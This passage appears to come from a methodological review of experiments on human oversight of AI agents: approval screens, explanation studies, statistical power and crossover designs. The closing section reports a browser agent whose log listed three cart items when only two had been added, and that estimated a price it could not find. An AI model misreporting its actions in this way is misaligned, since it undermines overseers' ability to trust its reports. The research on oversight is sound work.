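| Benign requests approved, of 120 | 110 (91.7%) | 108 (90.0%) | 105 (87.5%) | 103 (85.8%) |
| Correct decisions, of 240 | 164 (68.3%) | 176 (73.3%) | 186 (77.5%) | 194 (80.8%) |
| d' | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
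| c | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

With the plain prompt, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests. The log reduced that share by 22.5 percentage points, and the ledger reduced it by a further 8.3. Most of the improvement therefore came with the evidence itself, and organising it better added less.

Approvals of benign requests also fell, though much more slowly. The rise in d', which measures how well people tell unsafe requests from benign ones, indicates that reviewers with more evidence discriminated better. The fall in c indicates that they were also more ready to reject requests of either kind. Both changes reduce unsafe approvals. If people using the log had kept their d' of 1.60 but been as ready to reject as those using the ledger, they would have approved about 27% of the unsafe requests. Greater readiness to reject therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop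 from 32.5% to 24.2%, and better discrimination accounts for the remaining third.

This matters to anyone deciding whether to build a ledger, because a sentence at the top of the log urging people to be careful might also make them readier to reject. In this experiment the ledger group was more cautious, but it rejected only two more benign requests than the log group while approving 10 fewer unsafe ones. The estimates of d' are rough, however. The difference of 0.17 between log and ledger is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of the error that chance introduces), which is about 0.27 even if every decision is treated as independent. The figures also pool the decisions of all 20 people on each screen, and pooling a strict reviewer with a lenient one of equal ability gives a lower d' than either has alone.

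Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the difference in unsafe approvals between the ledger and the log. The adjusted difference was −7.9 percentage points, in the ledger's favour, with a 95% credible interval from −19.7 to 3.8. Given the model and its starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the ledger's true effect lies between preventing nearly 20 unsafe approvals per 100 unsafe requests and adding almost four. The experiment therefore does not rule out that organising the evidence has no effect.

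The ledger group also understood the requests better and decided faster. Decisions took 38.6 seconds with the log and an estimated 5.4 seconds less with the ledger (interval 0.1 to 11.0 seconds). On a standard questionnaire, people rated the workload at 44.3 with the log, 43.0 with the ledger and 27.3 with the plain prompt. Organising the evidence may have saved some time, but people still found it demanding to read.

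Stating the overall consequence showed no benefit for one type of request, violations that depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these with each screen. Such a statement ought to be most useful in these cases, and the researchers suspect that a single statement is too compressed to explain the chain. With only 30 decisions per screen, though, the tie could be due to chance.

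### Why 960 decisions are not 960 independent observations

Eighty people making 12 decisions each produce 960 decisions, but decisions by the same person tend to resemble one another. A suspicious reviewer rejects more requests of every kind, and someone who skims the screen on the first request will probably skim it on the ninth. Another decision from the same person therefore adds less information than a decision from someone new.

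The intraclass correlation, r, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between people. If r is 0, a person's decisions are no more alike than those of strangers. If r is 1, each person always decides the same way, and researchers learn nothing from asking them twice. The *design effect* gives the factor by which repeated decisions inflate the required sample:

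design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of relevant decisions per person, which is 6 because only unsafe requests count towards the rate of unsafe approvals. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses this formula for students taught in groups, reports that most values of r lie between 0.00 and 0.20. If r is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, so the 120 decisions about unsafe requests on each screen carry as much information as 80 independent ones.

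Ignoring the resemblance makes results look more certain than they are. Leppink (2015), in *Data analysis in medical education research*, demonstrated this with a simulated experiment on 450 students in 30 learning groups, half taught by a new method and half by another. The new method appeared to raise test scores by 11.1 points. The standard error was 2.1 when the analysis ignored the learning groups and 7.6 when it took them into account. Researchers normally want an effect to be at least about twice its standard error. This effect was more than five times its standard error in the first analysis, but only about one and a half times in the second.

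This common mistake is called pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36%.

With r at 0.1, the log's 22.5-point advantage over the plain prompt has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The advantage is therefore still unlikely to be due to chance, provided that the groups were comparable to begin with.

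Scenarios cause a similar problem because everyone in the experiment judged requests from the same fixed set. If the ledger happened to explain two of them especially well, it would look better in every decision about those two, however many volunteers took part. Adding volunteers makes the result more precise for these scenarios, but testing whether it holds for others requires more scenarios.

### How many people would be enough

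Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of independent decisions needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to 80% power. If the true rates equal the observed ones, 39/120 for the log and 29/120 for the ledger, the formula gives about 455 unsafe decisions per screen. Multiplying by the design effect of 1.5 and dividing by six decisions per person gives 114 people per screen, nearly six times as many as took part.

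The answer depends on r, which nobody knows in advance, and on how many decisions each person makes:

| Unsafe decisions per person | People per screen if r = 0 | If r = 0.1 | If r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76 | 114 | 152 |
| 12 | 38 | 80 | 122 |
| 24 | 19 | 63 | 107 |

The published interval is only slightly wider than it would be for independent decisions, so r may have been below 0.1 in this experiment, or the model's adjustments may have compensated for it. Even if r were zero, the study would have needed 76 people per screen.

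*Power contours* (2019) recommends plotting power against both the number of people and the number of trials per person, because the two are not interchangeable. In the table, with r at 0.1, doubling the unsafe decisions per person from 6 to 12 reduces the number of people needed per screen by 34, but doubling them again reduces it by only 17. Each screen would need at least 46 people, however many decisions each person made. Twenty people could never provide more information than 200 independent decisions, and in practice they would get tired if they made too many.

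With 20 people per screen, the study had only about a 20% to 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. With r at 0.1, only an observed difference of about 14 points or more would have been statistically significant, so a significant result would have overstated the true effect by about two-thirds or more. Hossain and colleagues' uncertain result is therefore less misleading than a significant one would have been.

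*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of AI support for sorting emails or pictures of birds. To calculate the sample size, the researchers simulated the experiment before starting and concluded that 85 people per condition would give them 82% power to detect the small effect that interested them.

### Plans, stopping rules and multiple comparisons

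Researchers running an experiment decide whom to exclude, when to stop recruiting, which outcome to emphasise and which statistical model to use. If they make these choices after seeing the data, they can, even without meaning to, try reasonable alternatives until one gives a significant result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) illustrates how serious this problem has been in psychology with a large project that repeated published experiments. Of the originals, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did, and the effects in the repetitions were about half as large.

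A preregistration is a dated plan that fixes these choices in advance. Yan preregistered the outcomes, exclusion rules and types of model, and labelled the later analysis of approved prompts as exploratory. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their study and described all its analyses as exploratory. Their results can suggest that a ledger is worth testing, but confirming them would require a new experiment with the ledger–log comparison preregistered as the main test.

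Researchers also need to plan when to stop collecting data. A researcher who checks the results after every batch and stops once they look significant has several chances to find an effect that isn't there. Five such checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the false-positive rate to about 19%, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*. Bogani and colleagues recruited in batches, but between batches they checked only who met the exclusion rules, not the results.

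Even a single analysis can involve many tests. Four screens form six pairs, so measuring five outcomes (unsafe approvals, benign approvals, comprehension, time and workload) gives 30 comparisons. If no screen had any effect, one or two of these would still be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests, each must pass at 1%. The ledger's speed advantage would fail this stricter test, since its interval only just excludes zero.

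The *Holm correction* is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect) with the full Bonferroni threshold, then loosens the threshold for each larger one and stops at the first that fails. Yan used it, and it changed one conclusion. The policy group blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the AI filter, and the ordinary 95% interval, from −25.8 to −3.2, excludes zero. After the correction, this difference was no longer statistically reliable, but the 20.1-point difference from the group that approved every action still was.

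### People who leave or are excluded

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but participants can drop out, which is easy to do online. Reips, Overlander and Bannert (2025), in *Dropout analysis*, warn that if one condition is more boring or tiring, the people who finish it will differ from those who finish the others. They recommend publishing a curve for each condition that shows how many participants remained at every stage. Even with equal dropout rates, the groups may no longer be comparable, because people may leave different conditions for different reasons.

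Uneven dropout is a real concern with approval screens. The log and the ledger were much more demanding than the plain prompt, and the volunteers were unpaid. If impatient people gave up on the log and the ledger but clicked through the plain prompt, the two demanding screens would look better than they are. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many people started but did not finish, so we can't tell whether this happened. The comparison between log and ledger is less likely to be biased in this way, since people found the two about equally tiring. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* asks medical researchers for a diagram that follows participants through the trial, which would show whether more people dropped out of the demanding screens.

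Exclusions by the researchers can have the same effect. In the bird experiment by Bogani and colleagues, 196 of 551 people failed at least one attention check, a hidden instruction that shows whether participants are reading. Of these, 130 were in the group without AI support, leaving only 85 people from that group in the analysis. The researchers suspect that this group overlooked the instructions because its screen did not normally contain text. Excluding so many people probably left the group unusually attentive, which would improve its results and make the benefit of AI support look smaller than it is.

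Dropout may also have differed between the groups in Yan's study. Of the 94 people in the randomised part of the analysis, 44 had the AI filter, 34 approved every action and 16 were in the policy group. Such an uneven split would be rare if each person was equally likely to be assigned to any of the three designs. Only the policy group had to set rules, and some people may have quit the study at that step.

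### How far the result extends

With proper random assignment and enough people, an experiment like this can measure a screen's average effect for the kind of people who took part and the cases they judged. Applying the result to everyday use requires further assumptions, the most doubtful of which is about how often requests are unsafe. Half the requests in this experiment were unsafe, but at work the share might be one in a hundred or less. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. In one version, where 10% of cases contained targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

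The error rates would also have different consequences. If reviewers with the ledger behaved as they did in the study while judging 1,000 requests, 10 of them unsafe, they would stop seven or eight of the unsafe requests and wrongly reject about 140 good ones. Most users would not put up with this for long and would probably start approving more requests, both safe and unsafe. Testing this directly would be laborious, because with one unsafe request in a hundred, a volunteer would have to make 600 decisions to see six unsafe requests.

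Twelve decisions in one sitting also reveal little about habits. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started by default in a mode where an AI classifier checks the agent's actions. A person who rarely sees an approval prompt may pay more attention to it, or assume that the classifier has already dealt with anything dangerous. An experiment that asks for approval every time can't distinguish between these possibilities.

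Experts might also respond differently. A developer who knows the system may spot a multi-step dependency that the volunteers missed, and so gain little from the ledger. But experience can also make people overconfident. Yan's study didn't test how experts respond, because it deliberately excluded people who work in the software industry.

The participants in these studies also had nothing of their own at risk. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were protecting an imaginary user's files, and Yan's participants received $10 whatever they decided. Bogani and colleagues offered £5 bonuses to the most accurate people in each condition, which rewards care but does not create the pressures of a job. People would probably read the screen more closely if their own bank account were at risk, but with a deadline in an hour they might approve whatever lets the agent finish.

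## Between-subjects experiments on explanations

In most experiments on explanations, a person has to answer a question, such as whether a mushroom is edible, and an AI system suggests an answer. Usually, some participants see only the suggestion, and others also see an explanation of it. Every participant sees some right suggestions and some wrong ones, so researchers can check separately whether an explanation helps people accept right answers and whether it helps them reject wrong ones.

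### When an explanation reveals a mistake

In one of the largest of these experiments, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 2022) asked 501 participants to imagine gathering mushrooms for a stew with the help of an app. The app ranked the species a photo might show and gave a percentage and the edibility for each. Participants said whether the mushroom was edible and whether they would pick it.

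A control group saw only the ranking, and three other groups each saw the ranking and one type of explanation. One group saw photos of each suggested species that were similar by the model's own measure. Another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap of the parts of the photo that had most influenced the classification. The third saw maps labelled with concepts related to mushrooms. The similar photos improved decisions the most.

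The experiment grew out of two earlier ones with an app that combined similar photos and heatmaps. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which had 410 participants. Those given explanations made better decisions than those without, but a lesson on how the AI worked made no measurable difference. The second took place in an artificial forest at an arts festival, where 328 visitors provided usable data. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* (XAI is short for explainable AI), by the same team, reports that explanations again improved decisions but that some of the findings about self-reported trust did not recur. Neither experiment could show whether the photos, the heatmaps or the combination had helped, so the third tested each type separately. The team added the labelled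 maps because visitors seemed to find the heatmaps hard to use, and most of those who had explanations said they had looked mainly at the similar photos.

While choosing photos for the third experiment, the researchers noticed that some explanations were reassuring and others raised doubts. For example, a heatmap that highlights the background instead of the mushroom suggests that something has gone wrong. They included both kinds of explanation. Explanations worked especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

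The average benefit of an explanation therefore depends on which cases the researchers choose. Suppose a type of explanation helps people reject 20 more wrong classifications in every 100 when it looks suspicious, but 10 fewer when it looks reassuring. If half the explanations of wrong classifications look suspicious, people reject 5 more per 100 overall. If only a fifth do, people reject 4 fewer per 100. The team picked its photos by hand from hundreds, so we can't tell from the experiment how often a real app's mistakes would come with suspicious-looking explanations.

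### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) expected explanations to expose errors but found the opposite. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job in insurance and finance, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each one, and gave their own score from 0 to 100. About 40% of the participants had some experience as recruiters.

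The researchers randomly assigned people to see the scores with or without explanations. Each person saw both accurate and inaccurate scores. Three scores matched the applicants' true suitability, which the researchers had estimated from the ratings of six graduate students, and three were biased downwards by 40%. The accurate and inaccurate scores came in separate blocks, in random order.

The explanation was a bar chart showing how much five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the bars were too low as well. In one case the chart showed the final grade strongly lowering the score, even though the grade was above average according to the CV. Participants could have found the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

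The people who saw explanations rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 in the other group. But they were no more surprised by the wrong scores, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate. As in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, trust ratings were practically unrelated to whether people had seen explanations.

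This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the effect was small. Having an explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how far people departed from wrong scores. The paper reports p-values below .001 for the overall effect of explanations and for its dependence on accuracy, but the published test statistics correspond to about .012 and .007. Both are still below the usual 5% threshold, but the evidence is weaker than reported. The errors were also unusually regular, since they were all large, ran in the same direction and came three in a row. An occasional error among many accurate scores might be harder to notice, with or without a chart.

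Explanations may lead even professionals to rely too much on AI advice. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), written explanations had this effect on healthcare practitioners who received AI advice about chest X-rays, although adding heatmaps reduced it.

### Higher ratings without better decisions

People can also prefer one explanation to another without making different decisions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 286 online workers to eight conditions. Each worker read 14 short scenarios about imaginary people and answered a multiple-choice question about each, such as what the character would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and five of its suggestions were wrong.

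One group saw no explanation. The others saw one of seven types:

- a sentence naming the most relevant feature of the scenario
- a counterfactual, which describes how the scenario would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to become the best one
- a small decision tree
- a probability for each answer
- the percentage of experts who had chosen each answer
- three similar cases with their answers
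- a relevance score for each feature

The researchers wrote all the explanations, so the experiment compares well-made examples of each type rather than the output of real software. When the agent's answer was wrong, the explanation supported the wrong answer.

Participants rated how explainable the agent was on a 30-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 210. Counterfactuals averaged 177 points and probabilities 145. Yet the researchers found no significant differences between the eight groups in accuracy, in trust, or in how often people followed right or wrong suggestions.

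People who had seen no explanation still had to respond to questionnaire statements such as "The explanations were useful". Strangely, their average score was 158, higher than that of the group shown probabilities. They may have been rating how sensible the agent's answers seemed. Across all participants, explainability ratings correlated strongly with trust (0.56) but only weakly with accuracy (0.15).

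The explanations may have differed in usefulness even though the experiment found no difference in accuracy. With about 36 people per group, a comparison between two groups would have had 80% power only if the true difference was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

Some studies do not report decisions. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025), participants reviewed loan applications with AI recommendations under one of four conditions. Average trust, on a five-point scale, was 2.98 without an explanation, 3.51 with a list of the most important factors, 3.87 with a contextual explanation and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that participants could question.

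Only 15 people took part, so each condition had about four. If one person in a group of four had rated their trust two points higher, the group's average would have risen by 0.5, about the size of each step in these results. Sunny states that the sample was large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but by the usual calculation, detecting a medium effect (half a standard deviation) between just two groups takes about 63 people in each.

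Even with thousands of participants, the trust ratings would not show whether explanations improved people's decisions. Each person used two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and one that Sunny had deliberately degraded to about 65%. Suppose people could judge 75% of the applications correctly alone, and interactive explanations led them to follow every recommendation. Their accuracy would rise by 15 points with the good system and fall by 10 points with the bad one, but their trust ratings might go up in both cases. The published averages combine the two systems. Sunny also observed that people accepted the bad system more readily when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, which may mean that the explanations made its errors easier to accept.

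The missing result is how often people accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones, for each system and type of explanation. It could probably be calculated, because the software recorded every decision.

Evaluations based on ratings are still common. In a within-subjects study, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to rate two ways of explaining verdicts on whether product reviews were fake. Participants rated explanations in ordinary language higher than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. These ratings are all opinions, and persuasiveness is an advantage only when the verdict is right.

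### The same support in two kinds of task

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar kinds of support on visual puzzles and verbal reasoning and found very different results for the two.

They began with a small within-subjects study of the puzzles. Each puzzle is a grid of patterns with one panel missing, which the person chooses from eight options. Twenty-seven people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, although their accuracy did not improve.

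In the main puzzle experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 100 people to five groups of 20, and each person solved ten puzzles. One group worked without AI, and another saw only the AI's answer. The third group saw the answer with an explanation written by a language model, the fourth saw it with a heatmap, and the fifth saw it with a probability for each of the eight options. In all four groups with AI, the AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four.

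People who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and the four groups with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI's answer clearly helped, but accuracy did not differ significantly among those four groups.

Cohen and colleagues also measured *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person replaced with the right one. In each group, the AI was wrong in 80 decisions. People with written explanations corrected 13 of these (16.2%), and people with probabilities corrected 30 (37.5%). But a test across all four groups with AI gave a p-value of .055, just above the usual threshold of .05.

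An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, describing a "persuasion paradox" in which written explanations increase confidence and reliance without improving performance, and sometimes make it worse. The current version has a new title and reports that the differences in error recovery were not statistically significant.

A p-value of .055 is hardly different from one of .049, and it does not show that the two displays work equally well. A more serious problem is that the written-explanation group and the probability group saw answers from different AI models. The researchers also chose a separate set of puzzles for each group, so that each model would be wrong on exactly four. The four that the probability group's model got wrong may have been easier for people. More participants would not solve this, because they would see the same mismatched puzzles.

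Low error recovery also differs from overreliance, because a person who rejects the AI's wrong answer and then chooses another wrong one has not relied on the AI but still counts as failing to recover. People working alone solved only about a quarter of the puzzles, so someone who ignored the AI might recover from only about a quarter of its errors. Probabilities may have helped people find the right answer by showing which other options were likely according to the model, while the written explanations might not have shown this.

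People did not make full use of the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed if it had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than ten percentage points apart, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% of the puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for the participants deciding for themselves. It would have recovered from 31.2% of errors, fewer than the participants did, but it would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers, compared with the participants' 75.8%.

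The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty people in four groups of 20 answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six. The same model supplied the answers.

| Task and support | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
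| Puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: AI answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: written AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, people with AI explanations accepted more right answers and recovered from more wrong ones. They were also the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%, and their advantage in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant. The evidence on error recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test statistic, 22.30, for both recovery and accuracy. Recovery rates differed by about as much between the LSAT groups as between the puzzle groups, where the recovery statistic was only 7.59, so one of the identical figures may be a copying error.

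A probability can only help people find errors if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. Probabilities were less useful here because, according to the earlier version of the paper, the language model often gave its chosen LSAT answer a very high probability whether or not the answer was right. The puzzle model's probabilities varied more and followed its accuracy more closely.

### The cost of checking

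The main theory for these mixed results is that explanations help when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, where they argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI answer against what they stand to gain, rather than accepting it blindly.

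A simple version of the theory can be written as a condition. A person gains from checking when:

p × s × L > c

Here p is the probability that the AI is wrong, s is the chance that the check will find the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and c is the effort of checking. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, a wrong answer takes 30 minutes to repair and a check always finds the error. Checking then saves an average of three minutes of repair work per answer. It isn't worthwhile if the only way to check is to redo the task, which takes ten minutes, but it is if an explanation cuts the check to one minute. If people need eight minutes to work through the explanation, they would do better to accept the answer without checking, and the explanation will not reduce overreliance.

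Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people in total, who used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. Some explanations highlighted the suggested path, so that people could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. These explanations reduced overreliance in difficult mazes, where finding the path alone took a lot of effort, but made little difference in easy ones. The researchers also varied how hard the explanations were to use and how much people could earn, and both affected overreliance.

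*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the related argument that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. A person can verify a highlighted path through a maze by looking at the walls, but a list of the words that influenced a classifier does not usually show whether the classification is right. This would explain why highlighting words in hotel reviews helped so little in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment.

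The mushroom results fit the theory well. Anyone can compare two photos, but a heatmap only shows which parts of the image affected the model's answer, and the user has to work out whether those parts should matter. The two tasks in Cohen and colleagues' paper also fit. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a person has to turn the sentences back into shapes and compare them with the grid, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. An explanation of an LSAT answer is text, like the question, so the reader can compare it directly with the argument. The researchers had also asked the model for a sentence or two on every answer option, which gave people something to compare.

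But the theory does not explain why AI explanations did so much better than expert ones on the LSAT questions. Both were short texts about the same kind of argument, so reading them should have taken similar effort. The AI's explanations may have contained more useful reasons or been clearer, since participants rated them as clearer. In that case, the quality of the content mattered as well as the effort of checking it.

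The job-applicant study is harder to reconcile with the theory. The chart directed people to five facts on a one-page CV, which should have made checking easier, yet people with charts followed wrong scores more closely than people without them. The charts may have failed to help because participants had no stated reward for accuracy, so L in the formula was close to zero and even a quick check may not have been worth the trouble. Another possible reason is that finding a mistake in the chart would not have told them the right score. Neither reason explains why the charts made people rely more on wrong scores. To explain that, the theory needs an additional effect, in which an explanation makes an answer more convincing to people who don't check it.

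In Silva and colleagues' experiment, the explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy or completion time. The theory can account for this, because many of the questions needed only common sense, so an explanation would have saved little effort. But it could also have accounted for an improvement, by assuming that the explanations had made the harder questions easier to check. Applying the theory after seeing the results generally has this weakness. Nobody measured both how long it took to check an answer with each explanation and how long it took to do the task alone in the mushroom, applicant, puzzle or LSAT experiments, so we risk calling an explanation easy to check only because it worked.

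*Cognitive fit* theory, a rival account, makes many of the same predictions. It holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task, so it also predicts that written explanations will help more with verbal arguments than with visual puzzles. Researchers could separate the two theories by keeping the form of an explanation the same and varying only the effort needed to check it, for example by linking a claim either to the exact line of evidence or to a 50-page file that contains it.

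### Pooled results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects from 106 experiments. It compared people working with AI to whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), a small loss.

In the same experiments, people with AI did considerably better than people without it (g = 0.64). Both results can hold because when an AI is more accurate than the people it assists, following its advice improves their decisions, but each time they wrongly override it they fall further behind what the AI would have achieved alone. The loss was concentrated in decision tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat either alone.

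Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in this result between experiments that gave people explanations and those that did not. However, the experiments with explanations may have had harder tasks or weaker AI. Comparing groups within the same experiment is more informative, and Haag (2026) did this in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*.

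Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all with tasks where participants chose between set options. The meta-analysis left out within-subjects comparisons of different kinds of support. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had AI advice alone (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 points.

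Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, and the most common concern was that researchers had not described how they assigned people to groups. The average gain from explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The 0.05 gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

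Haag found no evidence that the type of explanation alone made a difference. The categories were broad, covering explanations based on influential features, counterfactuals and similar examples. The same type can be easy to check in one task and useless in another, so averaging across tasks could hide the kind of contrast that Cohen and colleagues found.

The pooled measure is overall accuracy. An explanation that makes people accept more advice, both right and wrong, can therefore have an average effect close to zero and still harm the performance of a reviewer whose main job is to catch errors.

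Detecting an average gain of 0.09 with 80% power takes nearly 2,000 people in each of two groups. Every group in the experiments above had less than a tenth of that number, so these experiments can detect large benefits or harms from explanations but cannot settle whether a typical explanation has a small effect.

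## Within-subjects studies of agent traces and code review

Studies of people who review AI agents' work are much smaller than most experiments on explanations, and many have only 12 to 34 participants. Participants need some experience with agents or code, and each case can take several minutes to judge. To learn more from so few people, researchers often have each person use every version of a tool.

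People then serve as their own comparison. Researchers can subtract a person's result with one version from their result with the other, which removes whatever is constant about that person, such as a habit of skimming. The gain in precision depends on how consistent people are:

variance of the difference with n people in each of two groups = 2σ² ÷ n

variance of the difference with the same n people using both versions = 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ n

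Here σ is the standard deviation of people's results, and ρ is the correlation between a person's results with the two versions. Twelve people who use both versions give as precise a comparison as two separate groups of 24 people each if ρ is 0.5.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, used a within-subjects design to compare three versions of a code-review tool. Assuming a correlation of 0.5, they calculated that 34 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference. With three separate groups, they would have needed about 159.

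### What it costs to use every version

People change during a study. They get better with practice or worse as they tire, so whichever version comes second has an unfair advantage or disadvantage. The usual remedy is *counterbalancing*, in which half the participants start with the old version and half with the new one. Suppose the new version truly improves accuracy by T points and practice adds P points to whatever comes second. The measured benefit of the new version is then:

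old version first: T + P

new version first: T − P

average of the two orders: T

Practice effects cancel out in the average, but they still make people's results more varied, which widens the margin of error unless the analysis accounts for the order of conditions.

Counterbalancing works less well against *carry-over*, where using one version changes how a person uses the next. For example, a screen that lists an agent's assumptions may teach people to keep looking for assumptions when they switch to a plain trace. Suppose the new version's true benefit is T points, practice adds P points to whichever version comes second, and carry-over adds K points to the old version's results when it comes second. The measured benefit is then T + P for people who start with the old version and T − P − K for people who start with the new one, which averages to T − K/2. If T is 10, P is 6 and K is 8,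 the two orders give 16 and −4, and the study reports a benefit of 6.

Medical researchers often deal with carry-over by waiting until the first drug has left the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is rarely possible in software research because participants would have to unlearn what they learned. Researchers could instead analyse only the data from the first version each person used, but a study of 12 people would then have six people per version.

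The effect of a tool can also depend on what people used before it. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) defines a separate effect for each possible history. With two versions and two periods, there are three effects: one in the first period, one in the second period after using the old version, and one in the second period after using the new version. A single average would not show any differences among them.

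Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 software-engineering experiments in which each participant used every version, with a median of 21 participants. Only two experiments included carry-over in the statistical model, and another six tested for it separately. All 67 came from papers that cited a guide to these problems, so other experiments in the field probably handle them worse.

Participants can also compare the versions. After using a screen with links and ticks, they may be frustrated by a plain trace that they might have been content with on its own. They can often guess which version the researchers built and may rate it generously. This is more likely to affect their opinions than the number of errors they catch. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe experiments in economics and psychology where within-subjects and between-subjects designs led to the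 same result, and others where the results differed.

Each person also needs different tasks for each version, so researchers have to balance which tasks go with which version, as well as the order.

### What people miss in an agent's trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* contains three studies of Magentic-UI, a system in which an agent operates a web browser under a person's supervision. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

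In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people give the agent three tasks at once and then one of their own. The first three tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, collect a website's tuna appetiser recipes in a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could read a list of the agent's actions, open screenshots and take over the browser.

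Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium. In six aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it, a small error but the most common one for that task. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

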